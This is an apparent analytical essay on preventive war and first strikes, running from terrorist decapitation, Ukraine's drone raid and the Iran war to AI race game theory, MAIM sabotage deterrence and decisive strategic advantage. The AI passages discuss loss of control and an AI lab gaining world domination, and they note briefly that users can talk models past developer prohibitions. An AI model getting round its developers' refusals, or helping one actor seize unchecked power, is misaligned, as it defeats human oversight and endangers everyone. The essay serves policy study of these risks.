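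Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), followed 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008 and found the opposite, that groups ended sooner if they lost their leaders. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that didn't. The effect was half as large for groups that were ten years old and roughly zero for those older than twenty.

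Part of the disagreement comes from which groups governments choose to attack. Suppose there are 100 small groups and 100 large ones, and losing a leader raises any group's chance of collapse by 10 percentage points. Governments mostly attack the large groups, which are harder to destroy.

| | Collapses among groups that lost a leader | Collapses among groups that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
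| Large groups | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All groups | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Killing leaders works on both kinds of group here, even though the combined totals make it look harmful. But Jordan analyzed groups of different sizes and ages separately, so this can't be the whole explanation. The length of follow-up also matters. Jordan counted a removal as successful if the group then stayed inactive for two years, while Price followed each group over its whole life, which picked up slower effects.

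Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) addresses the selection problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns. Success is partly luck, so the two sets of campaigns should have been similar beforehand. After successful attempts, campaigns were more likely to end soon, governments were more likely to win, and insurgents made fewer attacks. This is the best design of the three, but it measures the effect only where a government had found a leader to target, and some attempts may have failed because the group was well organized.

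Jordan found religious groups unusually resistant to losing their leaders, while Price found them easier to destroy than nationalist ones. The studies agree that older groups are harder to destroy. In later work Jordan attributed survival to bureaucracy and popular support, since an organization with written rules and established offices can replace its leader. Governments have more of both than most armed groups, so the results for terrorists probably overstate how much killing leaders damages a state.

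American results in Iraq were similarly mixed. U.S. soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, but the insurgency grew. An airstrike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006, but sectarian killing kept rising for months. His organization later became the Islamic State.

### Ukraine's drones on Russian airfields

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin named "demilitarization" as one of his aims. In the first days, Russia struck air defenses, airfields and command posts to take away Ukraine's ability to fight. The strikes destroyed a good deal, but Ukraine had already moved many of its aircraft and mobile missile launchers. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv, and Ukraine kept its army. By 2025 Russia was regularly launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from bombers based far beyond the reach of most Ukrainian weapons.

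On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases using an option that Russia had not closed off. Over about a year and a half, Ukraine's security service had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks then carried close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Russia had defended the bases against missiles and aircraft coming from outside the country, but the drones took off a few kilometers away.

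Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated about 20, with about 10 destroyed, out of a fleet of more than 100 heavy bombers. These were mostly old types that Russia no longer builds, so a drone costing perhaps a few thousand dollars could destroy an aircraft that Russia can't replace. Days later Russia launched one of its largest attacks of the war to that point, with more than 400 drones and dozens of missiles. It also moved bombers to more distant bases and kept firing cruise missiles.

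The raid therefore removed less than a tenth of the target. It matters more as evidence that a stronger power's list of its opponent's options can be incomplete. Ukraine smuggled explosives into a country that had been at war with it for three years, which makes Fearon's suggestion that a frightened state might smuggle nuclear warheads into its enemy's territory sound less far-fetched. The bombers were also part of Russia's nuclear forces, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so this particular attack fell below whatever threshold its leaders had for using them.

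### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States soon joined in. The aim was to remove Iran's ability to enrich uranium to the level a weapon needs. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent when the bombing began. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency had also said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

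The strikes damaged Iran's centrifuges much more than its uranium, and the attackers lost their best source of information about both. Until then inspectors had access to every nuclear site Iran had declared, but Iran has since kept them out of all the bombed ones. On June 12, Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, reported that Iran was raising the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, which is weapons grade.

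The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, with a wider range of targets that included its leadership, missiles and navy. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the high command. About 50 senior officials have died in the war. The state did not collapse, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

Iran had prepared for such an attack since 2005, after watching Iraqi units freeze in 2003 when they lost contact with Baghdad. It gave each of its 31 provinces a military command with its own resources and authority to act alone, and it named successors several ranks deep for senior posts. But Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi attributed an early strike on Oman to units that the leadership couldn't reach, and a force that can fight without orders may also be slow to stop.

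Iran's other response was to fire missiles and drones at American allies in the region and to block the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Planners knew about that option, but it was hard to remove because mines, drones and small boats are cheap and easy to hide. The United States began an air campaign to reopen the strait in March and a naval blockade of Iran in April. The two sides agreed to ceasefires and signed a memorandum in June, but the truce collapsed in July after attacks on commercial ships.

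Iran used the pauses in fighting to rearm. Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) reported intelligence assessments that it had probably added Russian-made weapons during an eight-week truce. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported that American officials estimated in November that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower figure is more than half the estimated prewar stock. Another estimate put production at about 50 ballistic missiles a month. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, warned that such figures can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

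Production puts a floor under what bombing can achieve. If strikes destroy a share f of the missiles each month and factories add 50, the stock settles where losses equal output:

$$fS = 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{50}{f}$$

Strikes that destroy a tenth of the stock every month would bring it down to about 500 missiles and hold it there. The strikes would have to continue for as long as the factories kept producing, and the stock would grow by about 100 missiles in every two-month pause. The calculation leaves out the missiles Iran fires, which lower the stock, and those it buys, which raise it. Attacking the factories would reduce the stock further, but The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* reported Western assessments that key plants had survived months of attacks.

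On December 1, 2026, President Donald Trump said that most of Iran's military capability was gone and that "we don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Political Wire, *Trump Says He No Longer Wants Iran Deal*, 2026, citing CBS News). He intended to keep the blockade in place indefinitely. The blockade uses brute force against Iranian oil exports and coercion against the Iranian government, which can still choose how to respond.

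The same day, Iran's parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said the strait would stay closed until the blockade ended. ifeng's *特朗普：美国不再寻求与伊朗达成协议* (2026) reports that he threatened that if Iran can't export oil from the Gulf, no other country will, and that tankers, terminals and pipelines could all become targets. He accused Washington of using the blockade to draw Iran into a war of attrition, which favors the side with deeper reserves. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that three tankers had struck mines south of the strait on a route Iran had not authorized. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports that Iranian officials had also warned that week that if American strikes resumed, Iran might attack American data centers and fire missiles at American bases in Europe.

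Nine months of war have killed Iran's leader and destroyed much of its conventional force, but Iran can still close the strait. The American officials who estimated its missile stock also said its recovery had affected Trump's thinking about whether to strike again. In November he said the decision could wait until 2027.

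## What does an opponent do when it sees its disarmament coming?

Iran rearmed between rounds of bombing. A state that sees an attack coming can also strike first, while it still has its weapons. Schelling analyzed this danger in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", the ninth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men may want the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to.

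### Reciprocal fear

Suppose two nuclear states lose nothing if neither attacks. A state that strikes first loses 20, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. A state that waits and takes the first blow loses 100. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting costs it 100p on average, so striking first is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{20}{100} = 20\%$$

Neither state gains anything from war, yet either may start one. If one of them learns to find and destroy nearly all of the other's weapons, its loss from striking first falls from 20 to 2, and its threshold for striking first falls to 2 percent.

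In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government that thought such a report had a 5 percent chance of being true would launch if its threshold for launching were 2 percent, but not if it were 20 percent.

The other state can make the same calculation. If it would lose 60 by striking first, it waits until it thinks an attack is 60 percent likely. Its weapons haven't changed, but it now has more reason to expect an attack, so it moves closer to striking first.

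A small danger can grow as each side reacts to the other's fear. Suppose each side has a 1 percent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as an accident or a reckless leader, and otherwise attacks only out of fear. Each side knows what striking first would cost it, but its rival knows only that the cost lies somewhere between 0 and M, with every value equally likely. The chance p that a side attacks then has to satisfy

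$$p = 0.01 + 0.99 \times \frac{100p}{M}$$

| Highest possible cost of striking first (M) | Chance that each side attacks |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 125 | 4.8% |
| 105 | 17.5% |
| 99 or less | 100% |

When M is 200, fear only doubles the original 1 percent risk. As weapons get better at disarming, M falls, and the danger grows slowly at first. Once M reaches 99, any rise in one side's fear raises the other's by at least as much, and the equation's only solution is certain war. No nuclear state has ever attacked another out of such fear, so real governments are probably more reluctant to attack than those in the model.

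Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that countermeasures might defeat an AI-enabled first strike, as Fearon argues. But they warn that fear of one could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Schelling's remedy was to protect weapons rather than people. If both arsenals are so well hidden that a state would lose 90 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the threshold is 90 percent and neither side has much reason to hurry. He argued that a weapon that can kill people but can't destroy the other side's weapons gives its owner no incentive to strike first. Reducing the harm from the first blow also helps. If a state would lose 25 instead of 100 by being struck first, and 20 by striking first, it waits until it thinks an attack is 80 percent likely.

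### The promise a rising power can't make

A state may also start a preventive war, attacking even though it expects no attack for years, because it expects to be weaker later. In 1995, Fearon explained this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and the political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state are dividing goods worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. The declining state would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising one. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 6 and 4.

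The rising state has no way to commit itself to that split. It could hand over all of this year's goods, but these are worth only 1, so the other 5 would have to come from later years. By next year the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 10 percent, and the rising state will have no reason to hand over the rest. The declining state can expect at most 1 from waiting, so it attacks, even though both sides may know all of this and neither may want a war.

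The speed of the change matters. If the declining state's chance of winning will be 58 percent next year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.58 × 9 − 1, or 5.2, which is slightly more than fighting now. With these numbers, the change can pass peacefully only if that chance falls by no more than about four points in a year.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It knew its monopoly would end, and some Americans wanted to act first. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy an unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy.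 Von Neumann, the founder of game theory, also favored a preventive attack.

The American government first tried a treaty. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority with inspectors, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs before the controls began. Each side wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first, and neither could guarantee its own later behavior. The Soviet Union kept a large army within reach of Western Europe and built its own bomb as fast as it could, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

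American planners also doubted that a war would work. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but no surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun Western Europe.

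President Harry Truman never seriously considered preventive war. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in an August 1950 speech for a war to compel cooperation for peace, the government disowned the speech. Truman told the country a week later, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war." That September the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week.

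Moral objections clearly counted against preventive war, but so did the fact that the United States could devastate Soviet cities without being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last, since in 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. This history can't show what a government would do if it had both a monopoly and a reliable way to keep it.

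### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers expect advanced AI to shift power much faster than the atomic bomb did. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, argued that a state that built superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

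Rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on other targets. If everyone expects this, nobody should bid for dominance. The threat works like the one in Fearon's problem, except that the weaker side announces in advance that it will attack before the shift, hoping it won't have to.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails in several ways. A missile launch is unmistakable and comes from a known country, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, and a government could train a model in a hidden or underground facility. A rival that waits for a clear signal may never see one. An attack would also target a nuclear power, and the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack.

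Hendrycks has suggested drawing a clearer line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. He expects this "intelligence recursion" to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this line comes too late. Ordinary automated programming could turn into automated research with little outward change, and a foreign government would have to notice and respond almost at once. The threat of sabotage should also force rivals to accept inspectors, but a government needs the inspectors' information to know when to carry out the threat.

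Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy. If a developer saves a copy every week and takes two weeks to notice the damage, it loses about three weeks of work. An attacker would have to succeed nine times to set the project back six months. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11 percent of the ones it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

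### Living on a hair trigger

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised the more basic problem that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, an argument Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A project that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. The threat of attack would therefore stop working at a time nobody knows, and each side would watch the other for signs that this time was near. Mazarr and his colleagues expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

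Reciprocal fear is worse here than between nuclear states. A nuclear state can often safely doubt a warning because its submarines will survive even if the warning is real. A government whose only protection is sabotage loses that protection when the rival's project succeeds, so acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real one would both do it great harm.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers). They argue that security officials will understand the stakes and that even allies would have reason to fear a project running with little human oversight. This better supports the claim that states would have a motive for sabotage than the claim that sabotage would work.

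Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the question into three claims, with China as the side that falls behind:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China delays the American project by at least six months through attacks | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

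Their product is about 25 percent. Cyberattacks are only part of Delaney's case for the middle figure. China could also cut cables, hire criminals to damage power lines, or kill leading researchers. In the most extreme case, a nuclear explosion high above the United States could damage electronics across the continent and set AI development back by years. A gradual campaign would also let China show what it will not tolerate, which partly answers the objection about unclear lines. Russia prepares its air patrols without knowing exactly what would make a NATO country shoot, and Delaney thinks this uncertainty still restrains it.

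The estimates are one person's judgment, and the last two depend on each other. If China expected the United States to fight, it would be less likely to attack.

Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, studied preventive war more generally in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly to preserve in the late 1940s, and its leaders turned down preventive war. A country with an AI monopoly might have better tools than Truman had, and the rival it wanted to stop would be further from being able to hit back.

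Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, which would make them slower to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and visible evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change officials' minds. A conflict over Taiwan could also lead to an attack, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and an AI race would add to the tension over it.

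### The prize that justifies a first strike

A first strike can also pay because of what it wins. The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a nuclear first strike with a race to deploy human-level AI. In the nuclear case, let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. The strike costs I to carry out, and a failed one brings retaliation that does damage D. If waiting is safe, striking pays when the prize V is above

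$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With a cost of 1 and damage of 100, an attacker needs a prize of 102 if its chance of success is even, but only about 2 if its chance is 99 percent.

The formula fits together with Schelling's threshold. An attack with no prize costs I + (1 − π)D on average. That comes to 20 when π is 0.81 and to 2 when π is 0.99, the two costs in the earlier example. Greed and fear can therefore be added up. If the attacker thinks there is a chance q that the enemy will strike first and do damage of 100, the prize it needs becomes

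$$V = \frac{1 + 100(1-\pi) - 100q}{\pi}$$

At π = 0.9, the attacker will strike only if the prize is at least 12.2 when q is zero, or 6.7 when q is 5 percent. When q reaches 11 percent, the attacker will strike even if the prize is zero. Better disarming weapons lower the required prize both by reducing the first part of the sum and by alarming the opponent, which raises q.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

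Tan's main argument is that an AI race lacks even the restraint of the nuclear case. Here π is the chance that the new AI is safe, V is what it is worth to whoever deploys it first, and D is the damage if it is not safe. Everyone suffers that damage, whoever caused it. The first to deploy gets πV − (1 − π)D − I on average. If the loser gets no share of V, it gets −(1 − π)D. The damage appears in both, so it drops out of the comparison, and deploying first is better whenever

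$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

With an even chance of safety and a cost of 1, a prize of 2 is enough to make racing worthwhile. But deploying is better than a world without the AI only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". If the prize is 20, the winner's average payoff is −41 and the loser's is −50, yet both sides still race. A worse disaster widens the region without slowing either side down.

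A small difference in confidence makes the problem worse. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 percent chance. It then believes that going first avoids 100 × 0.05, or 5, in expected damage. This is more than the cost of 1, so it would deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". If governments trust their own AI more than their rivals', those most worried about disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

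Tan's claim that an AI race has no credible second strike rests on the large assumption that the winner will dominate its rival in every field. Wildeford and Delaney think that rivals could probably harden their nuclear systems well enough to keep a second strike without leading in AI. Delaney adds that a state can cut its command system off from outside networks, and that attempts to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads able to launch. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to accept whatever the winner demands.

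The simplest way to allow for this in Tan's model is to let the loser keep a share S of the prize, which raises the threshold for racing to I/((1 − 2S)π). With the same numbers as before, the threshold rises from 2 to 4 if the loser keeps a quarter of the prize and to 10 if it keeps 40 percent. The suicide region closes only when the loser's share reaches about 49.5 percent. A second strike therefore makes the race less urgent but doesn't end it, so relaxing this assumption weakens Tan's argument less than it first seems to.

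The more important assumption is that if one side holds back, the other will certainly deploy. If there is a chance h that the rival also holds back, going first adds a danger that might not otherwise exist. With the same numbers, the threshold becomes 2 + 100h. A 10 percent chance that the rival holds back raises it from 2 to 12, and certainty raises it to 102, the same as for a nuclear strike. So the size of the disaster matters again once each side thinks the other might hold back. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun, but the companies and governments now racing could still change course.

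### When both sides would rather stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing to work on safety. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent for a state that races and zero for one that pauses, but pausing lowers a state's chance of winning. The model measures the cost of a catastrophe, C, against a safe victory worth 1.

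In a simplified case, two evenly matched states each choose to race or pause. If they choose the same, each has an even chance of winning; otherwise the one that races wins. The loser gets nothing. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be, so pausing is better when C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C, so racing is better whatever the value of C. Tan's result therefore holds only if the rival races.

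The full model also varies the gap between the two states and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. It produces four situations:

- **Safe Harmony:** catastrophe looks so bad that both states pause whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the state that is behind races to overtake it.
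- **Preemption:** both race, which is most common when they are nearly level.

Pausing is easier to sustain when victory matters less. If the loser keeps 0.3 of the prize in the simplified case, two pausing states each expect 0.65, and pausing is better once C exceeds 1.3, rather than 2.3. A rival's secure second strike also helps, because it limits what a winner can take. Root reaches a related conclusion with different games, in which shared risks from misuse or loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

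Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving toward a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their examples include a 2023 poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Such polls are weak evidence of what a government would give up in a contest with a rival. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy can suit a state's interests and still fail because nobody can verify that others are following it.

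Raising the alarm may also make war more likely. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) points out in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that Burdette and Demelash's work implies war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Warning officials about loss of control makes a pause more attractive, but it may also persuade them that whoever wins will dominate the world, which makes a preventive attack more attractive.

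### Harden or stay exposed

Governments that want to avoid such an attack face contradictory advice. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that countries can stop one another's projects. They say a country should build its data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what it is doing.

Mazarr instead recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities, and formally promising not to attack anyone else's. He points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on each side's readiness to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

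Hardening raises the threshold for striking in Schelling's problem because it reduces what a state loses from the first blow. But a rival may see concrete and air defenses around a data center as preparation for an unstoppable bid for dominance. Hiding a missile submarine protects the ability to retaliate, but a hidden data center may be building the means to disarm the rival. Once the work is out of reach, the rival can no longer sabotage it, so the rival would have to attack during construction.

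Mazarr answers that superintelligence will come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no moment will justify a war. In the earlier example, a state could wait when its chance of winning fell by two points a year. If AI systems that do AI research produce a sudden jump, that chance may fall much faster. Mazarr accepts that leaders may come to believe in such a jump, and that this belief could be enough to make them act.

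### Showing restraint

The leading state can also try to solve Fearon's problem directly by showing that it won't misuse its future power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. The paper uses "trampling" to mean an attack on another country's survival by a state whose AI protects it from retaliation.

An adversary may hold off attacking even if it believes it could be trampled. Its decision depends on the chances that an advantage large enough to trample it can exist, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it. Suppose it puts these chances at 80, 70 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 28 percent chance of being trampled. If it rates the harm to itself from a preventive attack at 20 and from being trampled at 100, it attacks, because 28 percent is above its threshold of 20 percent. If only the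 last figure falls to 30 percent, the chance of being trampled falls to about 17 percent, and it waits.

That last figure is hard to move, partly because expensive gestures don't distinguish a peaceful state from a patient aggressive one. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful United States, which would pay up to 10 to signal good intentions. An aggressive United States would avoid the same war and also gain 50 by dominating its rivals later, so it would pay up to 60. So the United States can't prove it is peaceful with money it has already spent, or with an expense that comes due whatever it does later.

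A country that makes a public promise loses something only if it breaks it. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries have few ways to punish the United States once its advantage is overwhelming. Patell and Guest think an escrow arrangement is more promising. The United States would deposit assets that it would lose if it broke its word and get back if it kept it. If it stood to gain 50 from trampling, the deposit would have to be worth more than 50 when the temptation arose. If AI had made the economy ten times larger by then, a deposit that looked enormous when it was made might no longer matter.

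Intentions also change. If each new administration has an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, there is only about a 50 percent chance that three in a row will keep it. Patell and Guest add that power might make leaders more aggressive, and that there is no record of how leaders behave under such conditions.

The United States could make a firmer promise by removing its own option to break it, like the driver who throws out the steering wheel. It could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow other governments. Companies already write specifications for how their models should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty.

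A commitment to build AI systems that refuse to plan attacks would work only if other governments could verify it. They would need to know that the published systems refuse, that nobody has since altered them, and that no secret system exists. UN inspectors in Iraq could count missiles, but proving that a country has no hidden AI system would mean tracking most of its computing power. The refusals may also fail, since users can still talk models into doing things their developers forbid. An AI system that refused to plan an attack might still design a material or sensor that made the attack possible, or help build a successor that did not refuse. Locking the rule in across generations of AI would also make any mistakes in it permanent.

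Patell and Guest therefore suggest using several imperfect measures together, including regular diplomacy, which can at least show whether intentions are changing. These measures may not need to last forever, because adversaries who expect to catch up within a few years only have to believe that the restraint will hold until then.

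## Could advanced AI give one actor a lasting decisive advantage?

If rivals expect to catch up within a few years, the leader's restraint only has to last that long. Some writers on AI think rivals might never catch up, because the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom described this in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". The holder could then form a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and can block any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator or an AI system.

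Whether a technology gives one actor a decisive advantage depends on the competition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

Bostrom treated having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines them. Under this narrower definition, an actor needs both the ability and the plausible political will to stop every rival from developing technology stronger than the actor's own, while continuing its own development. A germ that killed 99 percent of people and spared a chosen few might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy, which would never release it. A treaty could also meet the definition if it gave one international project control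 of advanced AI and severely punished any country that broke the rules.

Under Pimpale's definition, rivals may keep their armies and governments, but they lose the option of catching up, and the dominant actor has to keep that option closed. A rival with nuclear weapons can resist, and a disarming strike may well miss some of those weapons, so it matters whether any route to dominance works without a nuclear strike.

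### How much is a lead worth?

Bostrom thought the answer depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, two projects would be unlikely to go through it at the same time, and the first could act before anyone else had comparable systems. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at once. He thought either result was possible for a takeoff of intermediate length.

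*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes abilities that improve gradually with more resources from abilities that jump. Planning is one of its examples. Some attractive moves turn out badly only several steps later. If a trap closes after eight steps, a planner that improves from looking four steps ahead to six still falls into it, but one that improves from six to eight avoids it.

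Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one actor could gain a decisive advantage even in a slower takeoff, because a short lead can contain years of progress once research speeds up. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, and the last of America's planned missile submarines would enter service facing sensors that nobody had expected until long after its retirement.

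Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing to gain such a lead in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the military advantage from superintelligence with that from nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the case for racing the dominance doctrine. Its supporters believe that once AI systems do most AI research, any lead can only grow.

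That belief needs a condition. Suppose two developers' AI systems double in ability every d months, and one developer is τ months behind. The leader's systems are then

$$2^{\tau/d}$$

times as capable, and this ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does. It grows only if the doubling time shrinks.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times |
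| 3.6 months | 3.8 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

The length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours.

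METR also examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic that month and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is good evidence for the feedback that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo rely on, but weaker evidence about dominance, because finishing tasks four times as long doesn't give a country four times the military power.

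### Keeping the lead long enough to use it

A lead gives little advantage if rivals can quickly get the same technology. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year later the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still only months behind. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month gap amounts to less than a factor of two.

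Public models may give a misleading picture of what leading developers have. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. A leader that keeps its best work secret can still read what everyone else publishes. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative redacted from METR's assessment, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

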